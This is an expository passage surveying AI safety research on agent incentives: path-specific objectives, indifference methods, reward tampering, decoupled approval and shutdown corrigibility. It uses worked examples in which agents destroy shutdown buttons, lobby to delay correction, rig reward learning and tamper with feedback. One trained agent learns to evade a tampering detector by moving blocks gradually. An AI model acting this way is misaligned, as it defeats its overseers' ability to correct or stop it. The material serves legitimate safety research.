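One example is AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS. It can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. The drug, the pneumonia and both treatments affect survival directly, but the headaches don't. A researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took painkillers only as often as they would have without AZT. Controlled experiments can answer this question, but not the same question about antibiotics, because the second question depends on the same patient's pneumonia both with and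 without AZT. The pneumonia with AZT would affect survival directly, while the pneumonia without it would determine the antibiotics.

Avin and colleagues call pneumonia a "recanting witness" because it takes one value along one path and a different value along another. More generally, experiments can't determine a path-specific effect if the decision affects some variable along an allowed path, and that variable then affects the outcome along both an allowed path and a blocked one. If there is no such variable, and no hidden factor influences several variables at once, experiments are enough.

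In a recommender system, user loyalty is a recanting witness because it affects later clicks directly, which the designer allows, and also affects later opinions, which the designer blocks. The problem doesn't arise with a single step, because the only blocked arrow starts at the decision itself, and an experimenter can set the decision either way.

A counterexample from the same paper, adapted here to a recommender, illustrates the difficulty numerically. It has three equally common types of user and two models of how users respond to an article.

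| Type of user | Loyal under the default | Loyal after the article, model A | Loyal after the article, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |

In both models the article raises the loyal share from one third to two thirds. No experiment can distinguish the models, because no user can both see the article and not see it. Suppose that loyal users, and only they, come to like cycling, and that a user later clicks only if they are loyal and like cycling. The path-specific score combines a user's loyalty after the article with the interest in cycling they would have developed under the default, so it counts users who are loyal in both cases. There are no such users in model A, so the article scores 0 there, but they are a third of all users in model B, where it scores 1/3.

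A simulator can supply the missing number because its programmer controls the chance events. The program runs the default, records how the users' interests develop, then rewinds and replays the same chance events with the article, inserting the recorded interests. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, describes a related method that infers the chance events behind a real sequence and replays them under another policy. The paper notes that the method relies on a correct causal simulator. That requirement is hard to meet here because simulators built on models A and B would both match every experiment and still produce different scores.

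Further assumptions can also fill the gap. Avin and colleagues mention that the problem disappears if all the relationships are linear, and Carey cites work that infers users' hidden opinions from gradual shifts in their behaviour. Carey is less hopeful about using the agent's own learned model, since it would have to predict what happens in a situation that cannot occur. A wrong estimate makes some of the agent's choices worse, but it doesn't restore the incentive as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's action.

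### A missing arrow

An error in the causal graph is more serious, because it can hide a real incentive. In an example from Carey, a decision D is 0 or 1, a variable W copies D, and the reward is W + D. The best decision is 1, which gives a reward of 2. If D stayed at 1 but W took the value it would have had under decision 0, the reward would fall to 1, so the agent has an incentive to influence W.

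Another designer might write the reward as 2D and draw no arrow from W to the reward. This diagram gives the right reward for both decisions, and the graphical test finds no incentive on W. The designer could never detect the mistake from the agent's results. Somebody would have to change W by itself and check whether the reward changed, which is difficult if W is a person's opinions.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that modellers often assume the causal model without much justification, and that safety analyses go wrong as a result. It proposes an algorithm that finds the agents in a system from data by looking for parts that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

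### Ignoring one channel without a default

A path-specific objective needs a default action, and a designer may not have a natural one. Taylor and Olah (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, propose a rule that uses the agent's own behaviour in its place. Write B for the channel that the agent should ignore, such as whether somebody presses its shutdown button, and U(C) for the value of the outcome C. Let d and d′ be probability distributions over actions, and define

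v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], with A drawn from d, A′ from d′, B from P(B | do(A)) and C from P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

Here "do" means setting a variable by intervention. The calculation uses two separate actions. A determines only the channel, and A′ determines everything else. A distribution d is optimal if no d′ scores higher against it:

d ∈ argmax v_d(d′), taken over all d′.

The agent's behaviour must be the best response to the channel state that this behaviour itself produces. Such a solution is called a fixed point. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that at least one exists, though the agent may have to choose at random.

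Taylor and Olah illustrate the rule with an agent that can take one of four actions.

| Action | Button pressed? | Value if unpressed | Value if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary agent destroys the button and scores 9. Under the rule this isn't a solution, because with the button held at "unpressed" the agent would do better to make 10 paperclips. But making 10 paperclips gets the button pressed, and with the button held at "pressed" the agent would do better to shut down. If it shuts down, the button stays unpressed, and making 10 paperclips is best again. The only fixed point is to shut down half the time and make 10 paperclips the other half. The chance of a press is then one half, so both actions score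 5, while destroying the button scores 4.5 and pressing it scores 2.5.

The agent therefore leaves the button alone, but it never gets the score of 5. Nobody presses the button when the agent shuts down, and somebody always does when it makes paperclips, so its actual reward is 0 every time. The rule has removed the motive to interfere, but in this game it has also removed all of the useful behaviour.

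### The coin flip

Another simple game shows a different drawback. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Afterwards, somebody presses a button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 6 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 4 if it isn't, and anything else is worth nothing. An agent that makes paperclips on heads and staples on tails averages 5.

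Taylor and Olah's rule draws the button's state separately from everything else the agent sees, so the button has a 50% chance of being pressed whatever the coin shows. A paperclip then scores 3 on average and a staple 2, so the agent always makes paperclips. It could base its choice on the coin only if the two products were worth the same, and even then it would have no reason to.

This is arguably exactly what the rule requires, since the coin matters only through the button, but a designer would usually want more. An agent that sees people reaching for its off switch should start winding down its work safely, without trying to affect whether they press it.

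*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* suggests a variant that keeps the evidence. It replaces P(b | a, e), the probability of a press given the agent's action and the evidence, with P(b | e), the probability given the evidence alone. After heads, the agent expects a press and makes a paperclip. But the variant has to assume a distribution over the agent's actions, and Taylor objected that this may not match what the agent really does. If people would never press the button on an agent that acted at random, an agent that assumed it acted at random would not bother to check whether they had pressed it. Taylor also worried that the agent might want to rewrite itself so that later evidence could no longer change its estimate of a press.

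A later objection is more serious, because it shows that the agent can exploit the correction. Suppose the evidence implies a 10% chance that the button will be pressed. The agent buys a lottery ticket and arranges for somebody to press the button if the ticket loses. If the button stays unpressed, the ticket must have won, so the formula gives the prize a weight of 90%. In reality the ticket almost always loses and somebody almost always presses the button. The agent therefore has a strong motive to control whether the button is pressed, which the correction was supposed to make it ignore.

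The exploit works because the variant treats the button's state as evidence about the lottery. Taylor and Olah's rule sets the button by intervention, so the button's state carries no information about the ticket. A path-specific objective handles both games correctly but requires a default action. It predicts the button's state from the present situation, including the coin, and holds that prediction fixed while scoring the agent's choices.

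## Can a reward depend on an event without giving a motive to bring the event about?

Designers often want an agent to respond to an event without trying to cause it. For example, a bartender should serve customers who have proved their age, but shouldn't give them that proof to sell more drinks. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot bartender and several ways to correct its reward.

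### The robot at the concert

The robot works at a concert venue, first at the door and later at the bar. Half the people who arrive are adults, and each person has a two-thirds chance of looking like what they are, adult or underage. At the door, the robot can give a person an "18 and over" wristband, refuse one, or check their ID. Checking always leads to the right decision, but it lowers the robot's reward by 1 because it bothers the customer. One time in a hundred, a human then checks the person's ID. If the robot made a mistake, the human corrects it and the robot loses 1. At the bar, the robot earns 1 for serving a drink to somebody with a wristband and loses 1 for serving somebody without one.

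Each half of this reward works by itself, but combining them causes a problem. With only the door reward, the robot gives wristbands to the people who look adult. With only the bar reward, it serves exactly the people who have wristbands.

Suppose the robot assigns wristbands honestly, by appearance. It is wrong about one person in three, and a human catches 1% of its mistakes, so penalties lower its expected reward by 1/300 per person. Half the people receive a wristband and get a drink. The expected reward is 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300, or about 0.50.

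Now suppose the robot gives everybody a wristband. A person loses theirs only if they are underage and a human checks them, which has a probability of 1/200. In that case the robot loses 1 and serves no drink. Otherwise it earns 1. The expected reward is 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100, so the robot gives everybody a wristband.

If the penalty for mistakes were raised above 249, the robot would do better by checking the ID of everybody who looks underage.

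### Events an agent can rig

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an event X by giving each complete history a number I_X, the probability that X happened in that history. The event is unriggable if, from any point in any history, the expected value of I_X is the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on. Otherwise it is riggable. The robot can't change anybody's age, so "this person is an adult" is unriggable, while "this person has a wristband" is riggable.

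A reward that depends on an event has the form

I_X R₁ + (1 − I_X) R₀,

which gives R₁ if X happens and R₀ if it doesn't. The bar reward has this form, with X as the wristband, R₁ as 1 for a drink and R₀ as −1 for a drink. If X is riggable and R₁ is easier to earn than R₀, the agent has a reason to bring X about.

### What would have happened under another policy?

The policy counterfactual replaces X with a new event Y: "X would have happened if the agent had followed a default policy". Write π₀ for the default policy, h for what the agent has seen so far and s for a possible starting state. Then

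I_Y(h) = Σ P(s | h) P(X | s, π₀), summed over all s.

The agent can learn more about the starting state but can't change it, and Armstrong and O'Rourke proved that Y is always unriggable.

If the robot's default is to check every ID, only adults would get wristbands, so I_Y is the probability that the person is an adult. The robot now expects to gain by serving people who are probably adults and to lose by serving anyone else, whether or not they have a wristband, so it goes back to giving wristbands by appearance.

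The default policy needn't be good, because the robot never has to follow it. Always choosing the ID action, which at the bar means serving at random, would earn an average of −1. The repair also gives the robot a reason to find out people's ages. The original robot wouldn't check an ID even if there were no penalty for checking, but the repaired one would check everybody's if the penalty fell below 1/3.

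The designer needs a model of what would happen under the default, as with a path-specific objective, and can no longer use the wristband to control whom the robot serves. If staff took the wristband from an adult who had drunk too much, the robot would keep serving that person, because they would have had a wristband under the default.

### An event the agent can't affect

The causal counterfactual keeps the wristband's authority. It ties the reward to two events that the agent can't affect: Y₁, which can happen only if X does, and Y₀, which can happen only if X doesn't. The reward becomes

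I_Y₁ R₁ + I_Y₀ R₀.

For the robot, Y₁ could be "a human checks this person and finds a valid ID" and Y₀ could be "a human checks this person and finds no valid ID". Serving a drink then earns the robot 1 in the first case, −1 in the second and 0 if no human checks.

The definition has four conditions. Y₁ and Y₀ must both be unriggable. The probability of Y₁ must never exceed the lowest probability of X that the agent could bring about, and likewise for Y₀ and the absence of X. Each event must be independent of the reward it multiplies. The agent must never be able to rule out both events. Armstrong and O'Rourke proved that an agent with this reward maximises R₁ once X is certain to happen whatever the agent does, and R₀ once X is impossible. A human can't have approved the ID of a person without a wristband, so Y₁ has probability zero and only the −1 for serving them remains.

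At the door, a person who looks underage has a 1/300 chance of being an adult whom a human checks. The expected bar reward is therefore 1/300 whether or not the robot gives them a wristband, so only the door penalties affect its decision.

This repair needs a suitable event, which may be hard to find. The human checks work because the robot can neither influence them nor tell when one hasn't taken place. If it knew that nobody had checked a person, serving them would bring no reward or penalty. The reward for serving a drink to an adult-looking person with a wristband is also only 2/299, so a penalty of 0.01 per drink would stop the robot from working at the bar unless the designer scaled up the bar reward.

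### Acting as if something could never happen

Effective disbelief gives the agent a constant reward c whenever some unriggable event Z happens, and its usual reward R otherwise:

R′ = I_Z c + (1 − I_Z) R.

The expected value of R′ under a policy is c times the probability of Z, plus the probability of no Z times the expected value of R given no Z. Neither probability depends on the policy, so the agent can increase the expected value of R′ only by doing better in the cases without Z. It therefore behaves like an agent that maximises R and assigns Z zero probability.

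If Z is "no human checks this person's ID", the robot acts as if humans check everybody. Giving a wristband to somebody who looks underage then has a 2/3 chance of a reward of −1 and a 1/3 chance of leading to a drink, which gives a reward of 1. The average reward is −1/3, compared with 0 for refusing.

The table gives the robot's expected reward per person under all four rewards, in units of 1/300, if it acts optimally at the bar.

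| Reward | Looks underage: give | Looks underage: refuse | Looks adult: give | Looks adult: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 296 | 0 | 298 | 0 |
| Policy counterfactual | −2 | 0 | 100 | 98 |
| Causal counterfactual | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Effective disbelief | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The disbelieving robot still obeys wristbands, but it does not prepare for the 99% of cases in which nobody checks. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that such an agent would bet against Z at any odds. It would accept losing 1,000 if nobody checks in exchange for gaining 0.01 if somebody does. The event must also really be unriggable. If the agent could affect Z, it would cause Z whenever c was more than it could otherwise expect, and prevent Z whenever c was less.

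For agents whose goal changes partway through a task, Armstrong and O'Rourke use corrective rewards, which the next section explains.

### Learning a reward function while acting

In the concert example, the designer writes the whole reward function in advance. Other agents learn theirs from people as they work, so a person's answer becomes another event the agent may be able to rig. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its reward function. Being a banker is easier, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1.

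A learning process is unriggable if the average of the reward functions it may produce, weighted by probability, is the same under every policy. It is uninfluenceable if it meets a stricter condition, that the reward function depends only on facts about the environment and the agent merely finds them out. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) of each reward function R in each environment μ, such that after any complete history h

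P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over all μ.

The same child can be in any of three positions, depending on what it knows about its parents:

- If they always agree, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable.
- If each is equally likely to say either thing, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is 1/2 whichever parent the child asks. But it isn't uninfluenceable. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent settles the reward function, so no earlier fact can have settled it.
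- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child simply picks its own reward function.

An unriggable process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward is 1 if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions without changing which side it will play. Each reward function has a probability of 1/2 whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps them because it is then rewarded for losing, which is much easier to do on purpose than winning.

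Riggable processes are worse because they can make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. In the third case, suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1. Under the banker reward function, asking the mother gives a reward of 9 and asking the father gives 10. Under the doctor reward function, the rewards are 0 and 1. Asking the father is better under both, but the agent asks the mother because it compares the banker reward for asking her, 9, with the doctor reward for asking him, 1.

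Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable learning process never accepts a guaranteed loss. Conversely, they proved that for every riggable process, the candidate reward functions can be replaced, without changing the learning rule, so that the agent does accept one.

### The envelope

The idea behind the policy counterfactual can also make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose a designer tells an agent to maximise the reward function that somebody will write and put in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can rig this by writing the function itself. Suppose the designer instead tells it to maximise the reward function that the person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. Forging the message is then useless, because the forgery contains no information about what the person would have written.

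In general, the designer picks a default policy π and gives each reward function the probability it would have had under π:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) P(R | h), summed over all complete histories h.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The default policy is to go to the mother, so her answer counts as the correct reward function. They ran Q-learning 1,000 times for each setup, and the table gives the average rewards of the policies it converged to.

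| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent, by its own count | Ordinary agent, by the correct reward function | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each says either, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say but has to visit her for the answer to take effect. In the second, it asks neither parent, so it gives each reward function half weight. It goes for the money and scores half of 10 minus the penalty for one move. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, though his answer isn't the one that counts.

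With this construction, people lose the ability to change their minds in ways the designer didn't foresee. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer has to settle a great deal in advance, down to what counts as "asking" and "a parent". In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) add that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it under the default policy. The agent also keeps an incentive to gather information about the reward function, which is usually welcome but could lead it to interrogate people by force.

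An agent's learning process can also be uninfluenceable if the agent treats everything people tell it as evidence about a fixed, hidden intention. The designer then has to specify how the evidence relates to the intention, because the agent never observes the intention and so can't learn the relationship from data. If the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

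### Judging the future by today's reward function

A reward function is usually a program on a computer, and a capable agent might rewrite it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that this would be the rational choice for a sufficiently capable reward maximiser. Tampering could give the agent the maximum reward at every step from then on, so it would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

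Current-reward-function optimisation removes the gain. Write S_t for the state at time t and Θ_t for the reward function in force then. At time k, an ordinary agent plans to maximise

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_{k+2}) + …,

and can raise the total by changing the later Θs. A current-reward-function agent instead maximises

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + …

The agent's next action can't affect Θ_k, which is already in force. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, and *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) adapts it to practical agents that learn value estimates.

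The agent's later actions will follow the reward function in force at the time, and the designer has to decide whether the agent should plan for this. Everitt and colleagues compare the options on a grid where a user wants diamonds, not rocks, in a goal area. The reward function initially favours rocks. The user corrects it if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles.

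| Agent | Optimal behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Changes the reward function to count both, then collects both |
| Current reward function, plans for changes | Avoids the user and the tiles, collects rocks |
| Current reward function, ignores changes | Neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles, collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual, with visiting the user as default | Predicts the correction, collects diamonds |

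The agent that plans for changes to its reward function protects it from accidents, but also from its user. The agent that ignores such changes plans as if its present reward function would govern all its future actions, so it has no reason to resist correction. It can waste effort, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and later pushing them out again. It also doesn't prepare for foreseeable corrections, whereas an uninfluenceable learner might avoid side effects that a later reward function would penalize.

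Everitt and colleagues suggest combining two approaches, so that an agent learns its reward function through a process whose result it cannot influence and also ignores possible changes to that process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process, and the agent has no incentive to resist.

These results assume that the reward function scores states of the world, not later reward functions, and affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the reward function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The method also does not protect the reward function's inputs. An agent could tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera, and the current reward function would count them as diamonds. In 2012 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from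 its camera. Everitt and colleagues point out that this works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, trained agents on a similar grid, where the agent can change the reward by pushing words around. The ordinary agent quickly learned to make rocks count toward the reward, because there were more rocks than diamonds. It collected more reward than the current-reward-function agent but gathered far fewer diamonds. The current-reward-function agent learned separate value estimates for rocks and diamonds and followed whichever one the current words named.

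### Feedback on an action the agent didn't take

The reward often comes from a person's judgement, so there is no program the agent could use to evaluate future states. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) consider an agent that can distort the supervisor's feedback before receiving it. As in MONA, the supervisor approves or disapproves of single actions, considering their long-term effects, and the agent maximises immediate approval.

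In the ordinary version, the agent takes an action and receives feedback on it. If the action distorts the feedback, the distortion counts in the action's favour. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It takes one, a, and asks the supervisor about the other, k. It then uses the feedback to update only its estimate of k.

Suppose the supervisor's approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives. An agent that gets feedback on its own actions receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering. If a decoupled agent tampers half the time, tampering adds an average of 5 to its feedback, whichever action the feedback is about. Working then averages 6 and tampering 5, so training favours working by 1, the true difference in approval.

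The proof for policy gradients, a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, is short. Let δ(s, k) be the true approval of k in state s, c the distortion and ∇ log π(k | s) the direction that makes k more likely. The expected update is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The last term separates into two factors because c depends on the action, which the agent drew independently of k. The second factor is always zero, so the distortion disappears.

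Q-learning needs one more correction because the policy changes during training. In periods when the agent often tampers, it also often asks about tampering. Questions about tampering therefore tend to coincide with inflated answers, even though the agent draws its action and its question independently at every step. Uesato and colleagues remove this correlation by making each update inversely proportional to the probability of asking the question. In a two-action test with 100 runs per method, the corrected agent preferred the right action on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs. The agent did so in 15 runs without the correction and in none without decoupling.

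### Throwing the scoreboard

The main experiment took place in a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks encodes the value of the feedback, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. The task is to gather small apples worth 1 each, then unlock a door and take a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent saw ever differed by more than 10 from the feedback the supervisor gave.

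| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on feedback it couldn't distort | 6% | 14.8 |

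The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably the rate of accidental bumps. The best decoupled agent matched it. Much of the improvement over ordinary training came from short-sighted approval alone. Agents trained that way still tampered when they came across a block on the way to an apple, but they didn't go looking for one.

The penalty failed although the detector behind it was accurate. When Uesato and colleagues tested the detector on an ordinary agent it hadn't seen before, it caught every episode with tampering. But the agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector.

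Decoupling mattered less in a second task, where the simulated supervisor disapproved of tampering. Each approval agent tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling, compared with 68% for ordinary training. In 1,000 small random problems with large distortions, the decoupled agent earned at least 80% of the supervisor's own return in every problem, while the agent without decoupling did so in 35% of them.

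The supervisor in all these tests was a program that knew the task well, and the 3D agents trained for about 100 million steps. A human supervisor could not give nearly as many judgements, and would have to judge actions whose results nobody sees.

The guarantee also requires the distortion to be the same for every question. Uesato and colleagues think this requirement is too strong for many real settings, because some actions may raise approval specifically for themselves. An assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is good. Suppose that tampering adds 10 only to answers about tampering. If the agent tampers with probability p, those answers average 10p, compared with 1 for working. Training favours working while p is below 0.1 and tampering once p is above it, so which one the agent learns depends on its initial value of p.

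## Can compensation make an agent indifferent to being shut down?

An agent that earns reward by working earns nothing more once people switch it off, so it has a reason to stop them. The counterfactual rewards in the previous section remove motives like this, but they require either a default policy or an event that the agent can't affect. With corrective rewards, which require neither, the designer lets the agent influence the event and compensates it with exactly the reward it would lose if the event happened.

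The idea comes from Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), which imagines people who have built an AI they don't fully trust and keep a detonator ready to destroy it. A capable AI would take control of the explosives before it misbehaved. But if it valued its own destruction exactly as highly as success, disarming the explosives would only complicate its plan, so it would probably leave them alone and the detonator would work. The designers would only have to adjust the numbers the AI assigns to outcomes, which they could do without understanding its goals.

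### Paying the difference

Suppose an agent expects a return of 10 if it goes on as before and 2 if people give it a new reward function. A compensating reward of 8 at the moment of the change raises the second return to 10 as well. If the agent expected 15 under the new reward function, the compensation would be −5. For a shutdown, the new reward function is one that rewards shutting down properly.

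Armstrong and O'Rourke write the payment as

C(h) = V*(R, h) − V(R′, π, h),

where h is everything that has happened up to the change. V*(R, h) is the highest return the agent could expect under the old reward function R if nothing changed. V(R′, π, h) is the return it expects under the new reward function R′ from its own policy π. They proved that an agent with this payment acts optimally for the old reward function before the change and optimally for the new one afterwards.

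Before the change, the agent expects V(R′, π, h) from the new reward function plus the compensation C(h). Since C(h) equals V*(R, h) − V(R′, π, h), the total is V*(R, h), and the agent can increase it only by doing better under R. After the change, the agent has already received the compensation, so its actions affect only its reward under R′.

The concert robot from the previous section can switch from its door reward to its bar reward in this way. A wristband is worth 1 at the bar, but the compensation is 1 lower for a person who has one, so the robot gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. It gives them to people who look adult, and later still serves whoever is wearing one.

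Armstrong's original construction tied the compensation to a random event, such as a quantum measurement that sets off the detonator. It groups all histories that are identical up to the event, then shifts the value of those in which the event happens until their average value equals that of the rest. If the AI worked out beforehand that the event was certain, the calculation would divide zero by zero, which is one reason to use a truly random event. Armstrong also warned that an AI that rewrites itself might keep the adjustment but undermine its purpose, for example by giving misbehaviour a higher value in histories where the event never comes up.

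### Why the payment has to keep changing

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, applied the idea to a shutdown button. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction, and they set five requirements for the button:

- The agent shuts down when somebody presses it.
- The agent doesn't try to prevent a press.
- The agent doesn't try to cause one.
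- Any other agents it builds also obey the button.
- Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal goal.

A fixed reward for shutting down fails the second requirement or the third. Suppose an agent can earn 10 by running normally, there is a 50% chance somebody will press the button, and blocking the button reduces the agent's reward by 1. If shutting down is worth 2, leaving the button alone averages 6 and blocking it gives 9. If shutting down is worth 20, leaving the button alone averages 15, but the agent can get 20 by pressing it. The agent is indifferent to whether the button is pressed only if shutting down is worth exactly 10.

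That value doesn't stay right for long. An agent that wins the lottery can achieve much more by continuing to run, so it gains a reason to block the button. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* gives the example of a gambler who receives the contents of a blue box, unless someone presses a button, in which case the gambler receives the contents of a red box instead. The blue box holds $100 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and the red box holds $50 to match the average. The gambler doesn't care about the button until learning that the coin landed tails, and then presses it.

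Soares and colleagues therefore make the payment depend on the agent's first action a. Write R_N for the normal reward function and R_S for the one that rewards shutting down. If somebody presses the button, the agent gets R_S plus

f(a) = E[R_N | no press, a] − E[R_S | press, a].

The expected total is then E[R_N | no press, a] whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent shuts down when it should, and it won't give up even a little reward just to change the probability of a press. Until it learns whether somebody has pressed the button, it acts the same as an agent that has only the normal goal and believes nobody will press it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists indifference and this kind of ignorance as separate designs, but notes that they are equivalent in a certain sense.

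### When the estimate is wrong

The payment is a difference between two predictions, and any error in it leaves the agent with some incentive to influence whether it is shut down. In the example with the 50% chance of a press, suppose the payment brings the value of shutting down to 9 instead of 10. Leaving the button alone averages 9.5 and blocking it gives 9, so the agent doesn't block it. But if blocking reduces the value by only 0.1, it gives 9.9 and the agent blocks the button. The value lost through manipulation provides a margin for error, which shrinks as the agent gets better at manipulation.

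Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the designer must calculate the compensation using the agent's own model of the world, even where that model is wrong. An agent that expects a reward of 10 from continuing to run is indifferent to a shutdown from which it also expects 10, whether or not those expectations are correct. However, the compensation then depends on prediction software, and an agent able to alter that software could increase its compensation by making the software predict a higher reward for running.

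### Interrupting an agent without changing its goal

Sometimes people only want to take over briefly, for example to stop a robot before it rolls into the road, without changing its reward function. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied how to keep an agent from learning to avoid such interruptions. They found that Q-learning doesn't need a compensatory reward for this.

Suppose the best action in the next state is worth 10 and stopping there is worth 2, but an operator forces the robot to stop. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a Q-learning program still uses 0.9 × 10 = 9 when it updates its estimate for the earlier action, because the update uses the value of the best next action even if the robot doesn't take it. The interruption therefore doesn't lower the estimate for the earlier action.

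Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the action that actually comes next. It would use 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and gradually learn to stay away from places where operators interrupt it. The corrective reward is the missing 7.2, or in general

γ[Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, a′)],

where a is the action that the agent would have taken in the next state s′ and a′ is the one the operator forced. With this payment, Sarsa learns as if nobody had interrupted it.

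Armstrong (2017) pointed out in *Indifference and compensatory rewards* that one formula covers both methods. The compensation is the agent's own valuation of the old reward function and policy minus its valuation of the new ones. An interruption changes only the policy, and Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning that its estimates don't depend on the policy the agent is following. A Q-learning agent's two valuations are therefore equal, and the compensation is zero.

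*Utility indifference*, an article on the reference site Arbital, argues that this result won't carry over to much more capable agents. Q-learning is easy to interrupt because it has no way to represent an interruption. An agent that understood its situation well enough to connect the off switch with its future rewards would not have this limitation.

### No reason to keep the button working

A payment that covers every loss also covers losses that the designer wanted the agent to avoid. Suppose the earlier agent, which expects 10 from running and 2 from shutting down, can gain 0.01 by using machinery that would run out of control after a shutdown. Using it lowers the value of shutting down from 2 to −100. The payment then rises from 8 to 110.01, so the agent expects 10.01 whether or not it is shut down, and it uses the machinery to gain the extra 0.01.

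Soares and colleagues proved that this holds however small the gain and however large the harm. Their example is an agent that writes the control software for a construction site and won't spend any effort making the machines stop safely. It also wouldn't spend any effort making sure that agents it builds obey the button. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* describes an agent that coordinates drones and won't give up anything to be able to land them before it shuts down. The designer can't fix this by punishing a careless shutdown more heavily, because the compensation grows by the same amount.

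For the same reason, the agent loses nothing by deleting the corrective term. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward function:

C(h) = V*(R, h) − (1 − ε)V(R′, π, h), with ε a small positive number.

With ε at 0.01, the payment in the example is 10 − 0.99 × 2 = 8.02, and the total after a change is 10.02. If the agent had sabotaged its future self so that it earned nothing under the new reward function, the total would be only 10, so the agent now has a small reason to avoid such sabotage. But the total without a change is also 10, so the agent has a small reason to cause the change if it can.

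### The car factory

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, argues that part of this problem comes from the model that Soares and colleagues used, in which the reward function sits outside the world and nothing can alter it. If the reward function is instead part of the world, an agent that judges plans by its present reward function has a reason to protect that function.

Holtman tested this in a simulated factory. At each step, an agent builds ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. An electric car is always worth 1. A petrol car is worth 2 until the public presses a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. The agent can instead build nine petrol cars and use the rest of its capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without lobbying, the public presses the button after six steps.

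Without a correction, the agent lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect. When one round of lobbying could delay the press by two steps, it prevented the press for all 25 steps of the factory's life. In a version where one round shifted the press by 0.6 steps, the agent stopped lobbying when the value of an electric car after the press was set to exactly 2. It lobbied for a later press when the value was 1.5 and for an earlier one when it was 2.5.

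Holtman's correction is a single payment at the moment of the press:

f = V(continuing under the old rewards) − V(an agent that follows the new rewards).

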